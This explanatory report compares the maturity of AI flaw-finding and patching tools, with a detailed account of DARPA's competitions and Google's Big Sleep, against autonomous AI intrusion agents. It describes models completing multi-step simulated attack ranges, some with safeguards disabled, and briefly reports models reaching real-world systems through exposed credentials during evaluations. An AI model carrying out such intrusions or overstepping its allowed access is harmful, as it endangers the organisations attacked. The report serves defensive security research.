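# AI bug-finding and automated patching versus autonomous AI attackers: which matured first

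## What is being compared, and what would count as maturing first?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a computer program that lets a stranger make the program do something its owner never intended. Since 2016, engineers have built machines that search programs for flaws and repair them without human help. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI agents can carry out a break-in from start to finish. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that chooses and carries out many steps with software tools to reach a goal. The question is which ability matured first, and whether the gap gave defenders any usable time.

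Drawing on the engineer Eric Drexler's argument about AI services, some people expect AI tools built for single, bounded tasks to arrive early enough to protect the world from autonomous agents. We can check that expectation in cybersecurity by comparing when bug-finding and patching tools matured with when autonomous attackers did.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a program prints name badges at a conference centre. Visitors type their names into a web page, and the program copies each name into a space in memory that holds 20 letters. The letter stored directly after that space is V for visitor or S for staff. The programmer forgot to check the length of the name, but nobody notices for years because every name fits.

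A mistake can sit in a program for years before it becomes a flaw. If the programmer wrote the copying code in 2015 but put the V-or-S letter next to the name only in 2019, an overlong name would have overwritten nothing important for the first four years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which was found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Flaws can enter at almost any point from the first design to deployment, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of them.

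Someone then finds the flaw by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means automatically testing a program with huge numbers of varied inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer sends the badge program a 5,000-letter name, and the program crashes. That name is a proof of vulnerability, an input that reliably triggers the flaw and so shows it is real. An exploit goes further by using the flaw to do something forbidden. Here, the exploit is a 21-letter name ending in S, which gets a visitor a staff badge. The flaw is a zero-day as long as no fix exists, usually because the maintainers don't know about it.

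The patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, takes one line, but even one line can go wrong. If the new check rejects every name longer than 20 letters, it stops the attack but also turns away an honest visitor with a 24-letter name. Even a good patch doesn't protect a conference centre until the centre installs it. Until then, the centre's machine is still vulnerable to an N-day, the security term for a publicly known flaw whose fix has been published. The time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given machine is the patch gap, and attackers are learning to use it faster. Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

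The best-known real flaw of this family is Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces the whole flaw to one missing comparison. The code never checked the length given in a message against the data that had arrived, so it read past the end of the message and could expose up to 64 kilobytes of private memory. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, the faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, a Google employee found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the OpenSSL project published the fix on 7 April. In network traffic recorded at four sites, the researchers saw no attacks before that day and the first attempts less than 24 hours after the fix came out. Almost two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular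 were still vulnerable.

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open databases for key dates in the history of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a public disclosure date for 98% of the flaws but a patch date for only 15.7%. They could not find when the vendor was told about any of them, and the dates on which particular organisations install fixes are not public. Most of their exploitation dates are really the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. This makes it hard to date attackers' progress as precisely as defenders'. Defenders tend to announce a first success, while the first known attack shows only that attacks had begun by then.

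### The steps of an intrusion

An intrusion is a break-in that goes from first access to control of systems or theft of data. Preparation alone, such as printing a false staff badge, does not count. The usual terms for describing intrusions come from the *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, in which MITRE, an American non-profit, sorts what intruders do into fourteen kinds of activity. Most of an intrusion can be described in five steps.

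Suppose the badge flaw also opens the staff pages of the conference centre's server. An intruder uses it to get in (first access) and checks which other machines the server can reach (exploration). The intruder finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file (stolen credentials), uses it to log in to a computer in the accounts department (spread), and copies the customers' payment records (the goal). Only the first step used the flaw. Installing the patch the next morning would close the way in, but the intruder would still have the password. From the spread onwards, the intruder may also look much like an employee. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, points out that intruders can move between systems with legitimate logins and the network's own tools, which may be harder to spot than tools they bring themselves.

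Gaining first access does not require a software flaw either. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code, and a password left on a public page is a weakness that no patch removes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published by the news site The Record, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Even perfect automated patching would not have prevented access in those cases.

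An intrusion also takes many steps, so skill at individual steps is little evidence that a model can complete a whole attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, makes this point in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its shorter exercises each test one skill. To test a whole attack, it built a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

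### What belongs to each side

Both defenders and attackers can benefit from finding flaws. Maintainers can use the 5,000-letter name to work out where to add a check, and a thief can use it to work out where to attack. When engineers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues say that they did. But fuzzers are now a standard protection for open-source software. Carlini and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Mythos Preview, expect language models to eventually become one too, though attackers may gain more from them in the meantime.

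Offensive and defensive skills overlap well beyond fuzzing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how AI developers could give defenders a deliberate advantage, pairs skills such as hiding in a network and detecting someone who hides there, and concludes that the two sets overlap heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term offence-defence balance for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and warns that tools for detecting flaws may help both. The two sides would not necessarily benefit equally from the same tool. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender who wants a guarantee of security must find and patch them all, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes.

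Writing and installing patches is purely defensive work. Publishing a patch also helps attackers somewhat, because the changed line shows them where the flaw was. Breaking into an organisation without its permission serves only the attacker, but the same steps done at the owner's request are a security test. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need controlled research of this kind, or they will be unprepared for adversaries who do it anyway. The risk is that attackers can use the same tools. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers used agent software designed for authorised testing, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

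A fair comparison is between AI tools that both find and fix flaws and AI agents that carry out a complete intrusion. Reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and an agent that has written an exploit must still use it to break in.

### Four stages of maturity

Existing measures of AI in this field mostly capture difficulty. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold if it can produce working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. AISI's scale, which *Asymmetry by Design* reproduces, runs from level 0, no skill, to level 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. Both describe the hardest thing a system can do, but not how often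 it succeeds or whether anyone uses it, which is what maturity means in ordinary engineering. A four-stage scale covers success rate and use, with matching evidence for each side.

| Stage | Finding and fixing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated once | The system finds a flaw and writes a working patch at least once, under any conditions | An agent completes every step on a test network at least once |
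| Reliable in tests | It succeeds in nearly all repeated runs on unfamiliar programs, and its patches leave normal functions intact | It succeeds in nearly all repeated runs on unfamiliar networks |
| Used in the field | Maintainers adopt its fixes for previously unknown flaws in software that people run | Investigators document a break-in at a real organisation in which an agent chose and carried out most of the steps |
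| Used at scale | Many projects rely on it routinely, and counts of repaired flaws rise | Many attackers rely on agents routinely, and counts of incidents rise |

Two results from 2026 show the difference between the first stage, demonstration, and the second, reliability. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled took over a better-protected network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. The newer models are therefore reliable, at least on that network.

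The last stage calls for statistics, which need careful reading. The head of the NCSC said that by November 2026 large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. These figures show repair on a large scale, but they don't show how many of the flaws an AI found or how many of the patches an AI wrote, and a system can be mature at finding flaws without being mature at patching them.

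The stages may also arrive out of order. A criminal can use an agent that fails nine times out of ten, because a failed attempt usually does the criminal little harm. A company that lets a machine rewrite its payment system needs a far lower failure rate. Attack agents may therefore be put to use while they are still unreliable, so comparing a defender's first demonstration with an attacker's first use in the field would give a misleading measure of who was ahead.

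A first demonstration and a dependable tool can be years apart, partly because small failure rates compound over many steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that completes a 32-step task three times in ten therefore succeeds at about 96.3% per step. To finish nine times in ten, it would need about 99.7%, which means failing roughly eleven times less often per step. An agent that looks nearly finished may therefore not be, though this is only a rough guide because real agents can retry a step or find a way around it.

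Test conditions account for more of the delay. AISI's ranges in April had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. For repair tools, the obstacle is that somebody has to check their work. Human experts who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The experts still checked the most serious reports one by one before sending them to maintainers. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

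None of this establishes how long the delay lasts. On AISI's ranges, the success rate rose from three in ten to every completed run in less than eight months, even though the later runs were on a harder network.

### A lead in dates and a usable head start

Suppose that a tool for finding and fixing flaws becomes dependable in January and attackers get its equal in July. Defenders lead by six months. Whether they can use those months depends on how long the protective work takes:

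lead > time to find + time to fix + time to install

If the badge program's maintainers need one month to find the missing check and two to write and test the patch, the patch is ready three months before the attackers arrive. A conference centre that installs it within a week is protected with almost three months to spare. A centre that takes five months to install it is still vulnerable when the attackers arrive, so the three-month lead doesn't help it.

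In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economic study of firms with early access to Mythos Preview, Mosk (2026) adds the condition that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. If they would not have, the repair prevents no attacks, and disclosing the flaw may still do harm on unpatched machines. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older measurement of 18 zero-days, in which the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. Mosk also warns that counts of fixes can overstate how much safer users are, because a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

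Heartbleed met or nearly met Mosk's condition. The flaw had been in public code for more than two years when Google found it, and Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently twelve days later. Google found it 17 days before the public announcement, but only some companies learned of it early. According to Durumeric and colleagues, Google patched its own servers on the day of the discovery, and the network companies CloudFlare and Akamai received private warnings and patched before the announcement. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, learned of the flaw on 7 April, when attackers could read about it too.

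## What did DARPA's competitions show about machines that find and fix flaws?

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has held two competitions for cyber reasoning systems, which are machines that find and repair flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, before language models were useful for this work, combined finding and fixing in the same machines. The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and produced an unusually detailed record of how automatic repair goes wrong.

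### Seven machines in 2016

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven machines met in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), the organisers had written flawed programs for DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. The machines worked from binaries, the compiled programs that a processor runs, and never saw the source code. Each machine protected its own copies of the programs and attacked its rivals' copies. Lunge Technology's archive of the final, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

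David Brumley co-founded the company that built Mayhem, the machine that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that an exploit earned points if it worked on rivals' programs, patched or not. For each patch, the organisers tested whether it blocked exploits, whether the program still worked, and how much extra memory and time the program needed. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem could do better by running the flawed original. DARPA also gave every patch to the other machines, which could search for a way around it or copy it.

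Mayhem looked for flaws by fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, follows the program branch by branch, and calculates what input would reach a given point. On the badge program, a fuzzer would try names until one caused a crash, while symbolic execution would work out that any name over 20 letters overruns the space. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%, although the fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had already reached a promising part of the code. To repair a program, Mayhem added general protections and a specific check for each bug it had found, then replayed its own tests to see whether the program still worked and ran at the same speed.

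Mayhem won $2 million even though it was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds, according to Computerworld. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the machines together exploited only 20 of the 87 flawed programs. Mayhem then entered the annual contest for human hackers at DEF CON, a security conference. Mike Walker, who managed the Cyber Grand Challenge, expected it to finish last, according to DARPA (2016). It finished last, in fifteenth place, but its score was less than 2% below that of the team above it. On two of the three days, it was ahead of some of the human teams.

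Automatic finding and fixing of flaws had reached demonstration, the first stage on the four-stage scale, by August 2016. This gave defenders no lead over automated exploit-writing, because the same machines wrote working exploits on the same day. But the contest did not require the later steps of an intrusion, such as stealing passwords and moving to other computers.

The programs were artificial, so the final revealed little about ordinary software. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem for about five minutes on each of the 37,391 programs in Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each and wrote 250 exploits that opened a command line on the machine, at $21 each. Finding flaws in real programs was already cheap, but the study produced no patches, and automatic repair was still limited to contests.

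### Rules for repairing real software

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, using real open-source projects written in C and Java. AI companies gave the teams credit to use their models. The machines no longer attacked one another. According to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report of the winners, Team Atlanta, each worked alone on code from the organisers. The August 2024 semifinal selected seven of the 42 entrants.

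The scored final began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, as *PatchIsland* (2026) describes, so an unforeseen fault could stop a system from working for the rest of the contest. The systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the material they needed to build themselves.

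*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of the final and draws on the organisers' database and the source code of all seven systems. Many of the researchers had belonged to Team Atlanta, which helped pay for the work, but they wrote the paper with organisers and members of two rival teams and sent drafts to every team.

The tasks imitated situations in software development. In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, as if a new version were about to be released. In a delta scan, it had six hours to find flaws introduced by a particular change. Systems could also judge whether a warning from a static analyser, a tool that reads code without running it, described a real flaw. They could then bundle a proof, a patch and a verdict that concerned the same flaw.

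A proof of vulnerability earned 1 to 2 points, a patch 3 to 6, and a verdict on a warning 0.5 to 1. A bundle, which linked related submissions, could add up to 7 points or lose as many if a link was wrong, because matching a crash to the wrong patch wastes a maintainer's time. Early submissions earned full points, and last-minute ones earned half.

The organisers also reduced a system's score on each challenge according to its error rate. A system lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if 50% were, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions, since 0.5⁴ is 6.25% and 0.6⁴ is about 13%. A team could submit some guesses with little penalty, but the penalty rose steeply once most of its submissions were wrong.

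The organisers supplied fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into one part of a project. For the badge program, a harness would pass each input straight to the code that copies names, so whoever wrote it would already have decided where to look. Five challenges came without harnesses, and the organisers left them out of the scoring, so the final can't show how well the systems would handle code that nobody had prepared for them. A flaw also had to cause a visible failure, such as a crash, a hang or an alarm from a detector built into the test version. A missing permission check that let visitors read the staff list would usually cause none of these.

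### From a crash to a patch

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, shows how the parts work together. Suppose a programmer proposes a new version of the badge program with new copying code that lacks a length check. The organisers send both versions to Atlantis as a delta scan. Atlantis compiles the code and divides the available money among its modules. It reserves a small part of the language-model budget for judging warnings, then gives a quarter to patching and the rest to two modules that search for flaws.

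Several fuzzers begin sending names to the program, while language models read the changed lines. A model that notices the missing check can write a short Python script to generate a 5,000-letter name instead of typing it out, and the fuzzers then vary the script's output. Zhang and colleagues found that every system that used models to create inputs for fuzzing had them write such scripts. If a fuzzer reaches the copying code without causing a failure, Atlantis can also pass that input to a model, which tries to work out what is still missing. Five of the seven teams fed their models' results to fuzzers, and three of those five, including Team Atlanta and Theori, also fed fuzzers' results to models.

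When a 5,000-letter name crashes the program, Atlantis repeats the crash in a copy of the organisers' test environment. It also tries the name on the old version, because only flaws that the change introduced earn points. Then it compares the chain of function calls behind this crash with those behind earlier crashes. If a 4,000-letter name has already exposed the same missing check, asking for a second patch would waste money. Atlantis's incomplete logs for the final show 1,003 proofs of vulnerability, of which 118 passed verification.

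The system must next find the root cause, which may be far from the crash. The badge program might fail only when it reads the damaged V-or-S letter, long after it copied the name incorrectly. A patch that rejects any letter other than V or S would stop that crash but still let a visitor's overlong name write an S. Four of the seven systems had a separate component for finding the cause before writing a repair.

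Atlantis gives the repair to eight patching agents with different designs, and stops when one produces a patch that passes its checks. The patched program must compile, handle the original 5,000-letter name without crashing, and pass the project's own tests. If it fails, Atlantis returns the error to the agent for another attempt. Before submission, Atlantis tries the patch against all the proofs it has collected, since one length check may prevent many crashes. It then bundles the patch with its proof. The logs contain 47 patches, of which 41 passed the contest's automatic verification. People reviewed the patches only after the contest ended.

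### Three ways to build a finalist

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined as many techniques as it could, on the principle that any method that finds something new is worth including. It also trained a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to fetch the code that a patching agent needs.

Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, used AI more sparingly. Its system, Buttercup, followed fixed procedures and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Four agents handled patching in sequence. The first found the cause, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the code and the last analyzed any failures. The team believed that mid-priced models would be good enough if engineers broke the problem down well.

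Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave its models the most freedom. In its system, RoboDuck, a static analyser and language models produced a long list of possible bugs. Agents then sorted through the list, tried to prove that the bugs were real and wrote patches.

The teams also disagreed about whether to submit speculative patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the finalists before the results came out, puts Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits among the cautious teams, which submitted no patch without a proof. Theori allowed itself up to two speculative patches for each one that a proof supported.

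| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Flaws found | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Patches counted | 37 | 24 | 63 |
| Correct patches | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Points lost for inaccuracy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Spent on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Total spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |

Theori ended with one more correct patch than Trail of Bits, but it also submitted 43 wrong ones, compared with Trail of Bits' five. Most of Theori's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. The penalty for wrong patches dropped Theori from second place to third, 8.7 points behind second. A maintainer would probably have penalized the guessing more heavily than the competition did, because somebody has to read each wrong patch before rejecting it.

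Days after the result, before the organisers had released any data, Trail of Bits (2025) attributed its second place to accurate patches and correct bundles. The figures released later support this explanation for its narrow lead over Theori, but they don't explain why Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits.

### What the published percentages count

At the semifinal, the organisers tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. They had planted 59 flaws in the projects' histories, and the systems also had to identify the change that introduced each one, according to *Direction for Detection* (2024). DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 flaws and patched 15. Eleven of the patched flaws were in C code and four in Java.

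A year later, the seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so two sets of percentages are in circulation. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, still have the old total, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) has the corrected one.

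| Round | Planted flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Final, first announcement | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Final, corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the systems identified. In the final, the systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified, compared with 15 of 22, or 68%, at the semifinal. Most of the apparent progress between the two rounds was therefore in finding flaws, and some of it may also reflect new rules. At the semifinal, a system needed its own proof before its patch could score, while in the final the organisers tested patches against proofs from every team.

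These totals also combine the work of seven systems. Even the winner, Atlantis, wrote only 31 correct patches in a contest with 63 planted flaws, well short of the second stage of maturity, which requires success in nearly all runs. DARPA ran the scored final only once, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between runs.

Planting the flaws gave the organisers a known total to measure against, and writing new ones kept the models from relying on remembered answers. Most were modelled on past flaws in real software. But planted flaws can be easier than natural ones. A few were backdoors that contained the word "flag", and the correct repair was to delete them. Results on such a set can't be used to estimate the success rate on flaws that programmers introduce by accident.

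The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours at the semifinal. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a bug. Carney's slides count any accepted proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a successful task, so $152 is not the price of a repair. Total spending per correct patch was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include searching and failed attempts, but not the two years of engineering work to build the systems.

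### Staying switched on

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. The most likely trigger was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its 4.9 million lines of code compiled into about a terabyte of files, which could crash a system that managed its disk space badly. The logs are too incomplete to prove this, and work left running from earlier challenges may have caused some of Theori's trouble.

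Other failures are better documented. Lacrosse, which finished last, ran out of memory on the computer that assigned its work and never recovered. Before that, it had produced more than 1,200 proofs, all for one flaw. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, but finished sixth because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, though it kept signaling that it was running.

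Because of these breakdowns, the scores are a poor measure of skill at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how hard the flaws were to find outside the contest. They ran ordinary fuzzers on each flawed part of the code, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. The fuzzers triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model.

The machines triggered 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Many Java programs read structured text and reject a fuzzer's random changes to it before the dangerous code runs. Some of the Java flaws caused slow responses or heavy memory use, which fuzzers also handle badly.

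The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read the changed lines and work out how to reach the mistake. In other cases the program decoded its input before using it. If the badge program unpacked a compressed file before copying the name, a fuzzer altering random bytes would mostly produce files that wouldn't unpack. A model can read the unpacking code, write a long name and compress it correctly. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of this advantage, because three systems that were little more than basic fuzzing and language models each found several of the 22. They did not test this conclusively by rebuilding the systems without their models.

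Both the fuzzers and the finalists missed seven flaws. Two of these required inputs that had passed through several steps of encryption or scrambling, and the models' errors accumulated across those steps.

If 22 of the 54 flaws the finalists found were beyond plain fuzzing, then fuzzing could have found the other 32. It could also have found two flaws that all seven systems missed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept working. AI therefore did help find flaws in 2025, mainly in Java and in recent changes to code, but it contributed considerably less than the total of 54 suggests.

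### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on patching. They tested an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis. For each of the 63 flaws, each agent received a working proof and the crash details, and had three runs to produce a patch. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, no longer failed on the proof, and still passed its functional tests. Two security experts then read the patches that passed.

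Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected 20 of those patches (37.7%). MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected 26 (45.6%). Going by the automatic checks alone, Claude Code repaired 84% of the flaws, but the correct figure was 52%. The checks also ranked MultiRetrieval above Claude Code, although it wrote fewer correct patches.

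A common mistake involved programs that never stop running. Suppose the badge program prints a group's badges in order, with each guest's record naming the next guest, and stops at a record that names nobody. If someone submits a group of three in which the third record points back to the second, the program prints the first badge and then alternates between the other two forever.

An agent limits printing to 100 badges. The bad file no longer hangs the program, and the tests pass because they all use small groups. But the program still doesn't detect a circle of links. It prints about 50 badges each for the second and third guests before it stops, and a legitimate party of 150 gets only 100 badges. The right patch keeps a list of the guests whose badges it has already printed and stops when one comes up again. Zhang and colleagues saw agents insert similar fixed limits when repairing flaws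 in PDFBox, a library for PDF files, and in Apache POI.

Other patches broke something that the tests didn't cover. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another was meant to keep an archive's files inside their folder, but it rewrote the links in the archive instead of only checking them. A third removed a line that released memory, so the program would keep memory it no longer needed.

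The finalists' systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither of the two agents had, but missed 9 that at least one agent had repaired under easier conditions. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. These rates are not directly comparable with the agents' because a team could decline to submit a doubtful patch.

Shellphish, a university team that had come third with a different machine in 2016, filtered its patches most strictly. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. However, the flaws it patched may have been easier than average, and it gave up volume for accuracy, producing about a third as many correct patches as Team Atlanta.

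The 2025 tests were weaker than those in 2016 in one respect, because teams had no access to one another's patches. In 2016, rival machines could study a patch and attack it in the next round. In 2025, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, and reviewers read the code. Trail of Bits says it designed Buttercup to submit proofs that might break rivals' patches, though it had to do this without access to them. The reviewers caught many bad repairs, so the official total of 43 is much more trustworthy than a count of patches that passed automatic tests, but it doesn't show how many of the 43 would withstand a determined attacker.

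### The flaws nobody planted

The contest used real code, so it also contained real flaws. At the semifinal, one system found a previously unknown bug in SQLite3, a widely used database program. When DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025, it counted 18 real flaws, 6 in C and 12 in Java. The affected project's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18. According to Carney's slides, the systems had written patches for 11, all in Java.

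Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12. Their count and DARPA's come from the same final, so they overlap and should not be added. Neither source explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues' count is probably more complete, because they had the full database and more time to sort through it, while DARPA published its figure at the award ceremony, when reports to maintainers were still pending. Every team's system found at least one real flaw, including Lacrosse's, which stopped working early in the contest.

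The systems therefore wrote patches for about half of the real flaws, compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. The sources count patches the systems produced, which is a lower standard than the third stage of maturity, where maintainers adopt the fixes.

All seven teams had to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used the technology in critical infrastructure. The competition versions were awkward to adopt because they ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source maintainers would need something cheap that runs on a single machine.

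## When did AI begin finding and fixing flaws in software people use?

In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep became the first AI agent to find a serious flaw in widely used software outside a competition. A year later, open-source projects had accepted dozens of fixes written by CodeMender, Google's AI repair tool. Finding flaws with AI became routine in 2026, but fixing them still depended on people, which put a strain on maintainers.

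### How Google's agent searches

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, an experiment at Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days. Two of its researchers, Glazunov and Brand (2024), gave a language model four tools like those a human researcher uses. A code browser shows the model any function in a program and the places that use it. A Python tool calculates precise inputs. A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it so the model can inspect the memory. With the fourth tool, the model reports success or gives up.

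Given the badge program, the model would read the code that copies names, guess that nothing checks their length, write a script that produces a long name, and run the program on that name. If nothing crashed, it would use the debugger to see how far the name had got, then try again. A reported success counted only after a separate component had confirmed the crash. Without that check, people would have had to sort real flaws from convincing descriptions of nonexistent ones.

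Glazunov and Brand tried Naptime on a set of tests from Meta. In the original tests, a model saw one source file and had to give a crashing input without reasoning first. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, had scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests about overlong inputs. It scored 1.00 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but only 0.20 with 20 attempts and no Naptime, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason.

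The gain was smaller on a harder set of memory errors. Some of Meta's test programs for these errors had an unintended easy crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without. They thought the tools still needed to improve substantially to make much difference to a researcher's daily work. Every test program was known to contain a flaw, while much of the skill in real research is choosing where to look.

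### The first SQLite flaw

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, joined the project, which became Big Sleep. The team gave the agent a starting point for its search. When programmers fix a mistake, they often leave a similar one elsewhere, and attackers search for these by hand. The team collected recent changes to the database program SQLite, showed the agent each one, and asked it to find related problems that remained in the current code.

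The flaw it found was in how SQLite handled a field that normally holds a column number but can hold −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function treated −1 like any other column number and wrote to memory just before the start of a list.

The agent first suspected that a recent change had mishandled the conditions in certain queries, and it ran a test that came with the change. The test failed because the team's copy of SQLite lacked an extension. The agent then searched the code for a built-in feature to replace the extension and wrote a new query around it. The program crashed, but in a different function from the one the agent had suspected. The agent worked out the role of −1 only after the crash, and then wrote an accurate explanation.

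The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, according to Google Project Zero. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were at risk and attackers had no patch gap to use. This is about the best result a defender can get, but people wrote the fix, and the agent found the flaw in a version that most users didn't have.

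Google described Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite as the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The word "exploitable" distinguishes it from a less serious SQLite bug that Team Atlanta's system had found two months earlier, at DARPA's semifinal. That earlier bug gave the Big Sleep team the idea of testing SQLite. Google had also used language models since 2023 to write fuzzing harnesses. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits those harnesses with helping to find new flaws in OpenSSL and other software, though the fuzzer found the flaws, not the language model.

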